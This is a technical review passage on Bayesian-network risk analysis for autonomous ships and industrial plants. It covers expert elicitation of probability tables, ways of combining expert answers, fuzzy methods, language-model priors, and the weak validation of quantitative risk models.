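With a weight of 0.3, routes were only 8% longer than the shortest ones, and the average hazard probability was almost three-quarters lower. But the worst of the 50 routes was about as dangerous as with a weight of 0.9. A low average does not protect a ship on a dangerous route, so the limit that Gezer and colleagues later added is an important improvement. The hazard probabilities come from the same network that chose the routes, so the trials show that the program reduces the risk the network calculates, but not that it prevents collisions.

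Gezer and colleagues simulated a ship, modelled on a 36-metre research vessel, entering the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway at 3 metres per second. A planning program changed the route as another ship moved through the area. It had to finish each new plan in about 17 seconds, the time the ship takes to sail 50 metres. One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, so roughly 88,000 fit into that time. This is enough for the program, although a larger Bayesian network could be slower.

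*Online risk modeling for autonomous ships with experimental results* (2019), a master's thesis at NTNU, presents a network for a ship using dynamic positioning. The tests began with computer simulations, then connected real control hardware to a simulated ship, and ended with a model ship in a laboratory. They covered three scenarios: a loss of situation awareness, extreme weather, and inadequate power and maintenance. When the probability of a high collision risk passed a set threshold, the controller acted to reduce the risk. The thesis concludes that the controller made the right decisions. The tests show that a controller can act on the network's output, but the author chose both the scenarios and the factors in the network.

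Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, made a tougher comparison, testing their controller against data from a conventional ship with an experienced crew on two coastal routes. They added an electronic chart to give the controller accurate information about its surroundings. Its speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crew's. This is reassuring for ordinary voyages, but two routes cannot show how the controller would handle a rare emergency.

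Johansen and colleagues also checked the system against safety and performance requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) describes such checks, in which a computer scores each simulated voyage on how well it meets a requirement. If a ship must always stay at least 100 metres from others, a closest approach of 130 metres could score +30 and one of 80 metres −20. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates the scores for situations not yet simulated, which helps testers look for failures. Such tests can find situations in which the controller breaks a written rule, but they do not check whether the network's probabilities are right.

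Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, compared three measures of risk in simulations and in field trials on the Trondheimsfjord, where an autonomous surface vessel followed an underwater vehicle. The measures were expected economic loss, risk to individuals, and the probability of a hazardous event. The choice of measure affected the planned path. For example, using economic loss might keep an expensive vessel away from rocks, while using individual risk might keep it farther from a small boat with people on board. Utne (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, still calls it a challenge to measure risk in a form that a control system can use.

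The AutoNaut, a small uncrewed vessel that is propelled by waves and gets its electricity from solar panels, spent 19 days collecting data off the Norwegian coast in March and April 2021. It ran aground after its batteries ran low in high waves and strong wind and its operators lost contact with it. *Dynamic Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Kristensen, Liu and Utne, 2022) uses the vessel as the case study for a dynamic Bayesian network of power and situation awareness. When power is short, the AutoNaut first shuts down its scientific instruments and then its module for advanced navigation and collision avoidance. Cloudy weather can therefore weaken the vessel's protection against collisions, which an analysis of navigation alone would miss.

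### When judgements control a ship

The probabilities in these networks come largely from expert judgement. Gezer and colleagues generated their probability tables from weights they set themselves, and they suggest surveying experts more systematically in future work. A reader of a written risk analysis can dispute a doubtful number before anyone acts on it, but on board a ship the same number can affect thousands of route comparisons before anyone notices a problem.

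When the program weighs risk against distance, the absolute size of the risk estimates matters as well as their ranking. Friis-Hansen's argument that a comparison between shipping routes only has to show which is safer therefore applies only partly here. If every risk index in the harbour example were a hundred times lower, the combined score for risk and distance would be about 113 for the direct route and 131 for the detour. The ship would take the direct route because its score is lower, even though the detour would still have about half the average risk. Absolute size also matters for the limit of 0.15.

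Simplifications in the network can matter as much as the probabilities. Gezer and colleagues divide depths of up to 200 metres into five equal bands, so the network treats water 7 metres deep the same as water 39 metres deep. Other nodes partly make up for this by covering the distance to shore and whether the ship is heading for shallow water. When several ships are nearby, the network includes only the one expected to pass closest. The program also assumes that other ships keep their course and speed, and it does not apply the international rules for avoiding collisions. The autonomous ship may therefore pass another ship on the wrong side, which could surprise the other crew and create a danger that the network does not include.

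The formula for the combined index treats collision and grounding as independent, although the network contains causes they share. Engineers adopted Bayesian networks partly to avoid assuming this kind of independence.

Data from real operations could replace some of the judgements. Autonomous ships have not yet had enough accidents to estimate a collision rate, but their operators can measure how often a radar misses a small boat or a radio link fails. *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* (2022) applies a network to a passenger ferry in trial operation. The paper identifies strong wind, battery health, communication delays and lost data packets as critical indicators, and recommends showing them to operators on shore. Operators who see the indicators can question the network's result more easily than if the network only sent a speed command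 to the engine.

Another approach does without a Bayesian network on board. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) converts the results of an STPA directly into a cost function, which a control program minimises as the ship sails. The method was also tested in simulation. It needs no probability tables, but designers still have to judge how heavily to weight each danger. *A risk assessment of an autonomous navigation system* (2025) combines STPA and Bayesian networks at the design stage, when developers can still change the system.

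None of these methods can account for a hazard that nobody has listed. Analysts can use STPA to find dangers that have never caused an accident, but the onboard network covers only the ones they put into it. In Gezer and colleagues' network, an engine-room fire would not count as a hazardous event.

A known hazard can also go unnoticed if the guidance system and the network rely on the same sensors. If the radar misses a kayak, the guidance system steers towards it and the network calculates a low risk. Utne and colleagues partly address this with a node for the reliability of obstacle detection. In fog, that node can raise the estimated risk even when the radar screen is empty, if the network's tables include the effect of fog on the sensors.

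### The international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code applies to cargo ships and took effect on July 1, 2026, but is not mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code emphasises risk assessment, robust design and cybersecurity. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when working from shore.

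IMO plans to use experience with this version to write a mandatory one. In December 2026, its safety committee is due to re-establish a working group on the code, and work on the mandatory text is scheduled for 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by July 1, 2030, and bring it into force on January 1, 2032.

The code requires the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which is hard to demonstrate from experience. Suppose conventional ships of a certain type have one serious accident per 100 ship-years. An autonomous fleet would need about 300 ship-years without a serious accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. If its owners made a major change to the control software during that time, the earlier years would be weaker evidence about the new version.

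A controller also needs a limit it can apply from minute to minute. Utne and colleagues cite an IMO criterion of 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk of death to crew members on new ships. Spread evenly over the year, this is about 1 in 88 million an hour. But a ship's risk is much higher during a harbour entry than in open water, so a controller that applied the hourly average everywhere might never let the ship into port. Utne and colleagues say it is highly challenging to translate yearly criteria into limits for a control system. They propose starting from the safety rules that STPA produces, such as keeping a minimum distance from other ships.

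## How expert judgement becomes conditional probabilities

Most of the networks described so far contain probabilities that someone had to judge, because accident records are too sparse to provide them. Zhang (2017), in *Predictive Risk Modelling with Bayesian Network for Maritime Applications*, mentions a maritime network with 46 variables whose probabilities came from only 93 accidents.

The number of judgements grows quickly with the number of parents. A node with three states and five three-state parents has a conditional probability table with 3⁵, or 243, rows. Each row needs two probabilities, since the third follows from the other two, so the expert has to supply 486. At a minute each, that takes about eight hours for one node, and many of the rows describe combinations that no mariner or plant engineer has ever seen.

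### Filling a table from a few answers

Analysts usually ask for a few numbers and calculate the rest by a rule. For the node with 486 numbers, the main options are:

| Method | What the expert supplies | Numbers needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | Every row | 486 | None |
| Intermediate nodes | Smaller tables for two groups of two parents, and one that joins them to the fifth parent | 90 | The grouped parents affect the node only through their intermediate node |
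| Functional interpolation | The 32 rows in which each parent is at its best or worst | 64 | Probabilities change smoothly between these rows |
| Best and worst rows, with weights | Two rows and a weight for each parent | 9 | Parents do not strengthen or weaken one another's effects |
| Ranked nodes | A weight for each parent and one number for the spread | 6 | The node follows an average of its parents |

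For yes-or-no causes, the most common shortcut is the noisy-OR rule, which treats each cause as an independent chance of failure, as with the tanks exposed to several fires. A fuller version includes p₀, the probability of failure when none of the listed causes is present:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^x₁ × … × (1 − pₙ)^xₙ

Here x is 1 if a cause is present and 0 if it is absent. With six causes, the expert supplies seven numbers instead of 64.

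In the ranked nodes method, the analyst places the states of every node on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average of the parents' positions. A normal distribution around that average, cut off at 0 and 1, gives the probability of each state of the child node. The analyst can use the parents' minimum or maximum instead of the average, for example when one bad condition is enough to spoil the result. Experts adjust the weights and the spread of the distribution by trial and error until the probability table looks right to them.

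Interpolation starts from rows that the expert has filled in. In its simplest form, which Zhang found in a study of ship collisions, the probability depends only on how many parents are in their good state:

P = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × number of good parents / number of parents

*Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) examines a more flexible version called InterBeta. It fits one beta distribution to the best row and another to the worst, then interpolates between their parameters for the other rows. If the best row is Beta(4, 1) and the worst is Beta(1, 4), a row halfway between them is Beta(2.5, 2.5). For a three-state node, each state's probability is the area under the curve over one third of the range from 0 to 1, so the top state has a probability of 0.80 in the best row and 0.23 in the halfway row.

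### A worked table for seeing another ship

Zhang asked navigators in Singapore how likely an officer is to see another ship by eye, depending on the visibility, the officer's competence and whether a lookout is present. The conditional probability table has only eight rows, so the navigators could fill in all of them, and their answers can be used to test the shortcuts. The second column below gives the midpoints of their combined answers. The noisy-OR column uses the first four midpoints, and the interpolation column uses only the first and last. The ranked nodes column uses equal weights for the three parents and a standard deviation of 0.15.

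| What is wrong | Navigators | Noisy-OR | Ranked nodes | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No lookout | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Low competence | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Poor visibility | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Low competence, no lookout | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Poor visibility, no lookout | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Poor visibility, low competence | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
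| All three | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The navigators thought that an officer could cope with one problem but not with several. Noisy-OR cannot represent this, because it assumes that each problem independently has a small chance of making the officer miss the ship. With all three problems, it gives the officer a 64% chance of seeing the ship, while the navigators gave 15%. Simple interpolation uses half as many answers and is never wrong by more than 0.17.

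An analyst could also reverse noisy-OR and treat good visibility, a competent officer and a lookout as three separate chances of seeing the ship. The largest error would then be 0.18, so choosing a rule that suits the problem can matter more than asking experts for a few extra numbers.

Incident records can sometimes be used to check whether noisy-OR fits. Iaiani, Tugnoli and Cozzani (2025), in *An Innovative Approach to the Identification of Reference Safety and Security Scenarios*, used records of 109 attacks on offshore oil and gas facilities. The probability of an explosion was 0.222 after one type of shooting and 0.923 after the use of explosives. For attacks that combined the two, noisy-OR gives a probability of 1 − 0.778 × 0.077, or 0.940. Iaiani and colleagues kept the rule because the records contained two explosions after such attacks, close to the expected 2.55. With so few cases,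 the test was unlikely to detect an error in the rule.

### Comparisons of the shortcuts

*Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2016) tests five methods on two simple examples from human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors. One of the methods was the rule that Røed and colleagues had used for offshore leaks. The methods had trouble representing factors that interact and relationships that are more uncertain in some places than in others. Functional interpolation had the least trouble, but the number of rows it requires doubles with each added parent.

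Blomaard and colleagues tested how well each shortcut could reproduce tables that experts had already filled in for three environmental and food-security networks. The largest table, from a network on polar bear survival, has 72 rows and 288 entries. One measure was the share of rows in which the shortcut and the experts agreed on the most likely state.

| Method | Numbers supplied | Rows with the same most likely state |
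|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 71% |
| InterBeta with a weight for each parent | 11 | 76% |
| InterBeta with a weight for each row | 78 | 82% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation, best version | 32 | 63–71% |

InterBeta with parent weights was accurate for a method that used only 11 numbers, but these are best-case results because a computer chose the inputs that reproduced the finished table most closely. An expert using a shortcut has no finished table to match. The original tables were also expert opinion, so even a perfect match would not show that the probabilities are correct.

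Experts may never have experienced the best or worst case that InterBeta asks about. Blomaard and colleagues therefore propose a variant, ExtraBeta, in which experts choose one fairly good and one fairly bad situation they know. The results were generally more accurate when the two situations were further apart.

### Combining several experts

Twelve navigators took part in Zhang's study, including three former captains with more than 20 years at sea and seven officers with two to five years. Each interview lasted one to two hours, and Zhang collected 11 completed questionnaires. The navigators disagreed widely. For a less competent officer in good visibility with no lookout, one navigator put the chance of seeing the other ship at 1% or less and another put it above 90%.

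The simplest way to combine such answers is to average them with equal weights. If three experts give 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the arithmetic average is 0.037, which comes almost entirely from the highest answer. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.01, just over a quarter of the arithmetic average.

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see information from the rest of the group and revise their answers over several rounds. The analyst then averages the final answers with equal weights. Revising can correct misunderstandings, but it may also bring the experts' answers closer together without making them more accurate.

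Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For offshore valves, a question might be how many of last year's 500 tests failed. Experts answer with ranges. If they are 90% sure of each range, about 18 out of 20 should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain only eight is overconfident and gets little weight. Very wide ranges would contain every true value but give almost no information, so the model also gives more weight to experts with narrow ranges. If the three experts above received weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their combined estimate would be 0.013.

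Calibration questions do not always distinguish between experts. In the study behind one of Blomaard and colleagues' networks, ten experts on pollinating insects had similar calibration scores, so the researchers weighted their answers equally. For rare accidents, it is also hard to find questions with known answers that are similar enough to the ones the experts must estimate.

Maritime studies often use weights that don't depend on past accuracy. Zhang gave more weight to answers that were close to everyone else's. For the row with all three problems, one navigator thought the officer would probably see the ship, while nobody else put the probability above 33%. That navigator's weight was 2.5%, compared with 9% under equal weighting. Weighting by agreement reduces the effect of careless answers, but also of a correct answer that nobody else gave.

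*Comparison of Fuzzy Bayesian Network Methods for maritime applications* (Gote, Stockbrügger and Sill Torres, 2025) weights experts by rank, education and experience, much as Zhen and colleagues did for offshore leaks. It also gives points for time at sea, but a senior academic who has never sailed can still score higher than a technician who has.

Experts also disagree about which nodes a network should have. For *Effects of the Background and Experience on the Experts' Judgments* (Hyttinen, Mazaheri and Kujala, 2014), six mariners and six researchers read the same four Finnish reports on ship groundings and drew a network for each accident. No two networks for the same accident were identical, and some had no cause in common. Across the four accidents, mariners included an inadequate route plan 13 times and researchers only four times. Mariners tended to choose navigational and crew-related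 causes, while researchers more often chose organisational and environmental ones. Averaging probabilities cannot correct these differences, because a cause that nobody draws gets no probability.

### From the answers to the accident probability

Zhang first gave the navigators a computer tool with two sliders, one for the lowest plausible probability and one for the highest. Users lost track of what the numbers meant, so Zhang switched to phrases such as "likely", which stood for 66% to 90%. The network kept these ranges throughout the calculation. For two ships that had met, it gave a collision probability of 0.594, with a range from 0.359 to 0.886. An earlier network by Det Norske Veritas had given a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

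The scale probably explains part of this gap, because its lowest phrase covers everything from 0% to 1%. A navigator who expects an error once in 200 encounters has to choose the same phrase as one who expects it once in 10,000. Zhang argues that readers should treat the result as a verbal rating, and that decisions depend on relative changes in risk.

But the order of the recommended safety measures also changed. Simulator training offered the best value when Zhang used the point estimates or the lower ends of the ranges, and better bridge teamwork offered the best value with the upper ends. Spare propulsion or steering equipment came third with the point estimates and last with either end of the ranges. The first two measures were close in every case, so a shipowner could reasonably choose either.

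In *Expert elicitation of a navigation service implementation effects on ship groundings*, Hänninen, Mazaheri and colleagues (2014) compared their models' results with the experts' opinions in words, a simple check that other studies could copy. The models estimated the effects of a service that receives a ship's planned route, checks it, and sends back information on weather, ice and traffic. According to Zhang, experts in a workshop judged only the probabilities that the service would directly affect, and most of the others came from earlier networks. The models predicted that the service would reduce accidents in the Gulf of Finland, but the comparison revealed some discrepancies. The experts may have expressed their beliefs badly in numbers, or the borrowed parts of the networks may have been wrong.

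### Fuzzy numbers

In many studies in this field, experts answer in words, and the analyst converts the words into fuzzy numbers. A fuzzy number assigns each value a degree of membership from 0 to 1. For "low", membership might be 1 for probabilities from 0.2 to 0.3 and fall gradually to 0 at 0.1 and 0.4. The analyst then combines the experts' fuzzy numbers and "defuzzifies" the result, reducing it to a single value that an ordinary Bayesian network can use.

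Suppose "high" has the same shape as "low" but is centred on 0.75 instead of 0.25. If two experts say "low" and one says "high", the average fuzzy number is centred on 0.417. An analyst who replaced the words with 0.25 and 0.75 would get the same answer. In this case the fuzzy calculation adds no information about the ship or plant, and its final step discards the vagueness that the fuzzy numbers were meant to express, whereas Zhang's ranges are kept in the result.

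Gote and colleagues compared three fuzzy methods on a network that predicts whether a ship will enter an offshore wind farm. Eight experts chose among seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high". The three methods gave final probabilities within one percentage point of each other. But some studies add another formula, which converts a defuzzified value X into a "fuzzy failure probability":

1 / 10^K, where K = ((1 − X) / X)^(1/3)

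This formula turns 0.7 into 0.176 and 0.3 into 0.047, which become 0.79 and 0.21 when scaled to add up to one. With one of the three methods, adding this step raised the probability that the ship would enter the wind farm from 44.69% to 57.57%, from the same expert answers. Gote and colleagues recommend calculating the results with more than one method.

Words are still useful for collecting judgements, as Zhang's experience with the sliders shows, but people use them differently. Zhang compares six published scales, one of which defines "unlikely" as below 10% and another as 20% to 35%. An analyst should therefore show experts the numerical range beside each phrase.

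### Default values and language models

Analysts can limit judgement to the parts of a network that lack data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Realising advanced risk assessment of vessel traffic flows near offshore wind farms*, learned the traffic part of their network from ship-tracking records and asked experts only about the probability and consequences of hitting a turbine. They estimated each learned probability as

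(records of this state + 1) / (records in this row + number of states)

A row with no records therefore gives every state the same probability. For a yes-or-no variable with one failure in eight records, the formula gives a failure probability of 2/10, or 0.2.

A language model could supply a better starting value than equal probabilities. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, asked language models for the conditional probabilities in 80 public networks, on subjects from healthcare to finance. They found the answers meaningful and useful as priors to combine with data. If an analyst gives a model's estimate of 0.05 the weight of ten records, the updating rule used above for near misses raises it to 1.5/18, or 0.083, after one failure in eight records. Calibration questions could help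 the analyst decide how much weight to give the model's estimates.

Tests on public networks may overstate how well language models perform, because the models may have seen the networks in training. *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (2025) found some well-known networks unsuitable for testing for this reason. In that study, models drew the arrows rather than filling in the tables, and they performed considerably worse on larger networks.

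Engineers have begun to use language models to analyse industrial risks too. In *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems*, Liang, Meng and Mu use a specialised model to describe how a battery installation's functions depend on one another, then turn the description into a Bayesian network. They want to rely less on subjective expert knowledge, but the model learned from text that people wrote, so it may repeat their mistakes. Asking it several times also does not provide independent opinions.

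## Whether the models predict accidents

A Bayesian network produces a probability whether the judgements in it are good or bad, so engineers need a way to check it. They call this validation, but use the word for very different tests.

| Test | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic is right | The propane network gives 0.2720, like the fault tree | The program calculated correctly |
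| The model reacts sensibly | More fog raises the probability of a collision | The causes push the result in the right direction |
| Experts find it plausible | Captains recognise the causes of a grounding | The model has no error that is obvious to those experts |
| It agrees with another model | Two collision models give similar probabilities | The models are consistent, which means little if they share data |
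| Its predictions match later outcomes | Valves fail about as often as forecast | The probabilities were about right for the events tested |

A model can pass the first three tests even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose an officer is tired on one watch in ten, and the chance of a collision in an encounter is 0.0002 with a tired officer and 0.0001 with a rested one. The average chance of a collision is then 0.00011, and it rises by 9%, to 0.00012, if officers are tired on two watches in ten. An analyst who had set both collision probabilities a hundred times too high would see the same 9% rise.

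### Validation without accident data

Researchers often validate a Bayesian network built from expert judgement by asking the experts who helped to build it whether they agree with the result. Experts seldom disagree with their own judgement, so Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) looked for harder tests while modelling how long passengers take to get through Australian airports. In *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, they present seven kinds of validity they found in psychometrics, the field that measures things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

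| Kind of validity | Question about the network |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Does it fit into the existing literature? |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? |
| Content | Does it include all the relevant factors and states, and no others? |
| Concurrent | Do parts of it match the same parts of related networks? |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? |
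| Predictive | Does it behave like the real system? |

An analyst asks most of these questions separately about the arrows, the states of each node and the probabilities. Some of the tests are quick and catch real mistakes. For example, a node with one state for more than twelve people and another for fewer than twelve has no state for exactly twelve. The analyst can also test extreme conditions. If no passengers arrive, the airport network must give a probability of 1 that nobody is processed, and a collision network should give a collision probability of zero when there are no other ships.

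Pitchforth and Mengersen consider face validity the weakest kind of validity, and suggest asking experts who did not help build the network. *Using occurrence data to map the elements* (2022) reports that experts from outside the project judged the barriers in a model of collisions in congested waterways, and that the researchers also mapped incident data onto the model.

Pitchforth and Mengersen allow an analyst to test predictive validity against a hypothetical model when no data exist. A network can therefore pass all of their seven kinds of test without anyone comparing it with a real outcome. In their view, evidence of validity accumulates across tests, but it does so only if the tests are independent. Many maritime networks use probabilities from the same Det Norske Veritas networks, so two of them may agree only because they use the same numbers.

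Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, list flaws in quantitative risk analysis and sort them by how badly they damage the result. At the lowest level, the analysis leaves out so much about its sources or methods that nobody can tell whether the work was sound. Results that exactly meet an official risk target and calculated frequencies far below the known ones are both ranked as worse flaws than a slightly wrong failure rate. Comparing calculated frequencies with known ones would have caught the kick probability of 6.60 × 10⁻³⁴ mentioned earlier.

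In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) reviewed theories of validity, methods for validating a particular analysis, and the evidence behind claims made for risk analysis in general. They pointed out that researchers have paid much less attention to validity than to applying risk analysis. Goerlandt and Khakzad had built networks described above, for oil spills and tank fires respectively.

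### What published papers check

*The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 papers published in *Safety Science* from 2010 to 2019. It found no relationship between how often researchers tried to validate a model and the industry, country or type of model. A sample of this size could easily miss moderate differences between small groups, such as maritime networks and chemical ones. Sadeghi concluded in *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* that validation is not common practice among researchers and that practitioners lack clear guidance on how to do it.

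Even a paper with "validation" in its title may not test any predictions. *Validation of risk analysis for ship collision in narrow waters* (2021) uses a Bayesian network with fuzzy inputs, and validates the results with three axioms and a sensitivity analysis. In this literature, the axioms usually require that:

- a change in a parent's probability changes the child's probability;
- the size of this effect is consistent;
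- several causes together have more influence than some of them alone.

These axioms test whether the model's output changes sensibly when its inputs change. The tired officer example satisfies the first axiom with either set of collision probabilities, and an analyst can check all three axioms without any collision records.

*The Development of a Bayesian Network Framework with Model Validation* (Vojković, Kuzmanić Skelin and colleagues, 2021) validates a network of ship groundings by predictive and diagnostic inference. Predictive inference sets the causes and calculates the chance of an accident, while diagnostic inference assumes an accident and calculates the likely causes. Both use the network's own probability tables, so they can reveal absurd results but cannot show that the tables are right.

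Vojković and colleagues list 29 variables in their network. The probability tables for eight of them draw on accident statistics, and the table for one draws on a traffic study. The tables for the other 20, including all those about the crew, come from experts, from a network that Det Norske Veritas published in 2003, or from both.

The accident statistics, like the grounding reports discussed earlier, leave out safe voyages. Vojković and colleagues give cruise ships a higher risk by day because the ships are more active then. But if 70% of accidents and 90% of voyages happened by day, the risk per voyage would be almost four times as high at night.

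*Probabilistic approach for characterising the static risk of ships using Bayesian networks* describes a network learned from European port inspections. The paper uses a sensitivity analysis to assess what it calls predictive validity. The results agreed with the official criteria for a ship's risk profile and with other studies of inspection data. But the network uses the same parameters as the official profile, so some agreement was likely from the start.

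### Predicting severity after an accident

Researchers can use much larger data sets if they start from accidents that have already happened. *Probabilistic Modeling of Maritime Accident Scenarios Leveraging Bayesian Network Techniques* (2023) uses 5,660 accidents from around the world between 2005 and 2020. Its network covers the type and severity of the accident, loss of life, the time of year, the time of day, and the type and size of the ships. The paper checks the results with a sensitivity analysis and historical accident records.

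Comparing a model with accident records tests prediction only if the analyst kept those records out of the model. The usual method is to build the network from, say, 80% of the accidents and predict the other 20%. This held-out group would contain 1,132 of the 5,660 accidents. If the network got 78% of them right, the 95% confidence interval would be about 75% to 80%.

The same test is almost useless on smaller data sets. *Assessing the accident severity level of passenger vessels in Indonesia* (2025) relates 17 risk-influencing factors to severity in 46 accidents. Testing on a fifth of them would use about nine accidents. If a network predicted seven of those nine correctly, also 78%, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

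The accuracy also needs a baseline. If 80% of accidents are minor, someone who always predicts a minor accident is right 80% of the time without a model.

Even an accurate prediction of severity doesn't show how likely an accident is. The two are separate factors:

P(fatal accident) = P(accident) × P(deaths | accident)

Suppose one type of ship has an accident once every 1,000 years and 20% of its accidents are fatal, while another type has one every 50 years and 5% are fatal. The second type has five times as many fatal accidents a year, but a network built only from accident records would make the first type look more dangerous.

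### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

Conventional risk analyses have not done well in tests either. In the European project ASSURANCE (1998–2001), seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and equipment for loading and unloading ships and trucks. The teams included regulators, consultants and research institutes, and all received the same documents. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002).

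Six teams calculated accident frequencies, while the seventh only counted the barriers that would have to fail. The teams then repeated the calculations with the same pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

| Event | Independent assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
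| Break or disconnection at the truck loading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Break or disconnection at the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about the pipe arose because some teams assumed it was in use for all or most of the year, while one assumed 20 hours a year and another a single day in 100 years. For the truck loading arm, one team estimated a frequency of 0.0021 a year, while no other estimate exceeded 0.000006. That team had also counted the possibilities that the truck moves during the transfer and that somebody connects a flange badly, and it had to guess because it found no general data on these causes.

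People who build Bayesian networks face the same choice about whether to include human causes. Leaving them out may make the analysis too optimistic, but including them may make it depend mostly on guesses. The benchmark cannot show which estimate for the loading arm was closest to the truth.

Lauridsen and colleagues found good agreement among the teams on which events were most and least likely, even though their frequency estimates differed. They report that all six teams considered the rupture of a truck's tank the least likely event, but the teams' estimates were not unanimous on this in either round. In the first round, one team's estimate for the 10-inch pipe was lower than its estimate for the truck. In the second, another team raised its estimate for the truck from 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which moved the event from last place to fourth of eleven in its ranking.

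The teams disagreed about consequences as well. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people exposed for half an hour ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof broke.

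Such differences affect where people may live. The Dutch limit for new installations was a one-in-a-million risk of death per year for somebody who is always at the same spot. The average distance from the plant at which the risk fell to this limit was 820 metres in one analysis and 1,676 metres in another. An accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year would affect 20 people according to one team and 2,000 according to another, although Lauridsen and colleagues had invented a dense population near the plant to make differences easier to see.

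Rae and colleagues point to this and similar benchmarks, in which estimates differed by up to six orders of magnitude. They argue that a method cannot be accurate if competent teams get such different answers from the same information, and therefore reject the claim that quantitative risk analysis gives the total risk accurately enough to base decisions on. They still think it probably helps people design safer systems, but found no controlled evidence that it does so better than cheaper qualitative methods.

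A tenfold error in a Bayesian network would thus be unremarkable by the standards of the methods that networks are meant to replace. To find out whether networks do better, researchers could have a dozen teams analyze the same plant, half using networks and half using fault trees. The results might vary more with networks, since mariners and researchers came up with different causes even when they read the same grounding reports. If the teams using networks agreed more closely, that would not prove their results were more accurate, because teams that copy failure rates from one handbook will agree even if the handbook is wrong.

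### Why years without accidents prove little

Suppose one analyst estimates a plant's accident frequency at 1 in 10,000 years and another at 1 in 100,000. If accidents occur at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability of no accident in n years is exp(−λn).

| Plant-years observed | Chance of no accident if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of no accident if the rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
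| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.905 |
| 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.37 |

A run of 1,000 plant-years without an accident is only 1.09 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one (a probability of 0.990 compared with 0.905). A company with 20 similar plants would need 50 years to collect even this much evidence, and the plants would change in the meantime. Rae and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a plant with a predicted rate of one accident in a million years operates for 40 years. The plant would probably have no accident even if the true rate were a hundred times higher.

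An accident is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. One accident in 1,000 plant-years would favour the higher estimate by a factor of about nine. Experience can therefore discredit a very low estimate quickly, but confirming such an estimate takes a very long time.

Forecasts are easier to test when many sites are pooled. The 11,059 European sites mentioned at the beginning had 62 major accidents in four years. If each site had published a forecast in advance, an analyst could add up the forecasts and compare the total with 62. Allowing for chance, a count of 62 is consistent with an expected total of about 48 to 79, so a total forecast of 6 or 600 would clearly be wrong. This comparison would test the forecasts on average, not the forecast for any one site, and every site would have to define a major accident in the same way.

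### Events that are common enough to test

A model that predicts accidents also predicts more frequent events along the way. Suppose a plant has one dangerous disturbance a year and three independent barriers, which fail with probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.05. The accident frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year, and 1,000 plant-years should bring:

| Event | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Disturbances | 1,000 |
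| Failures of the first barrier | 50 |
| Failures of both the first and second barriers | 2 |
| Accidents | 0.1 |

An analyst who thinks the first barrier fails only once in 200 times will estimate the accident frequency at 1 in 100,000 and expect five failures of that barrier instead of 50. The record of barrier failures can easily show which analyst is right about the barrier, although the number of accidents cannot.

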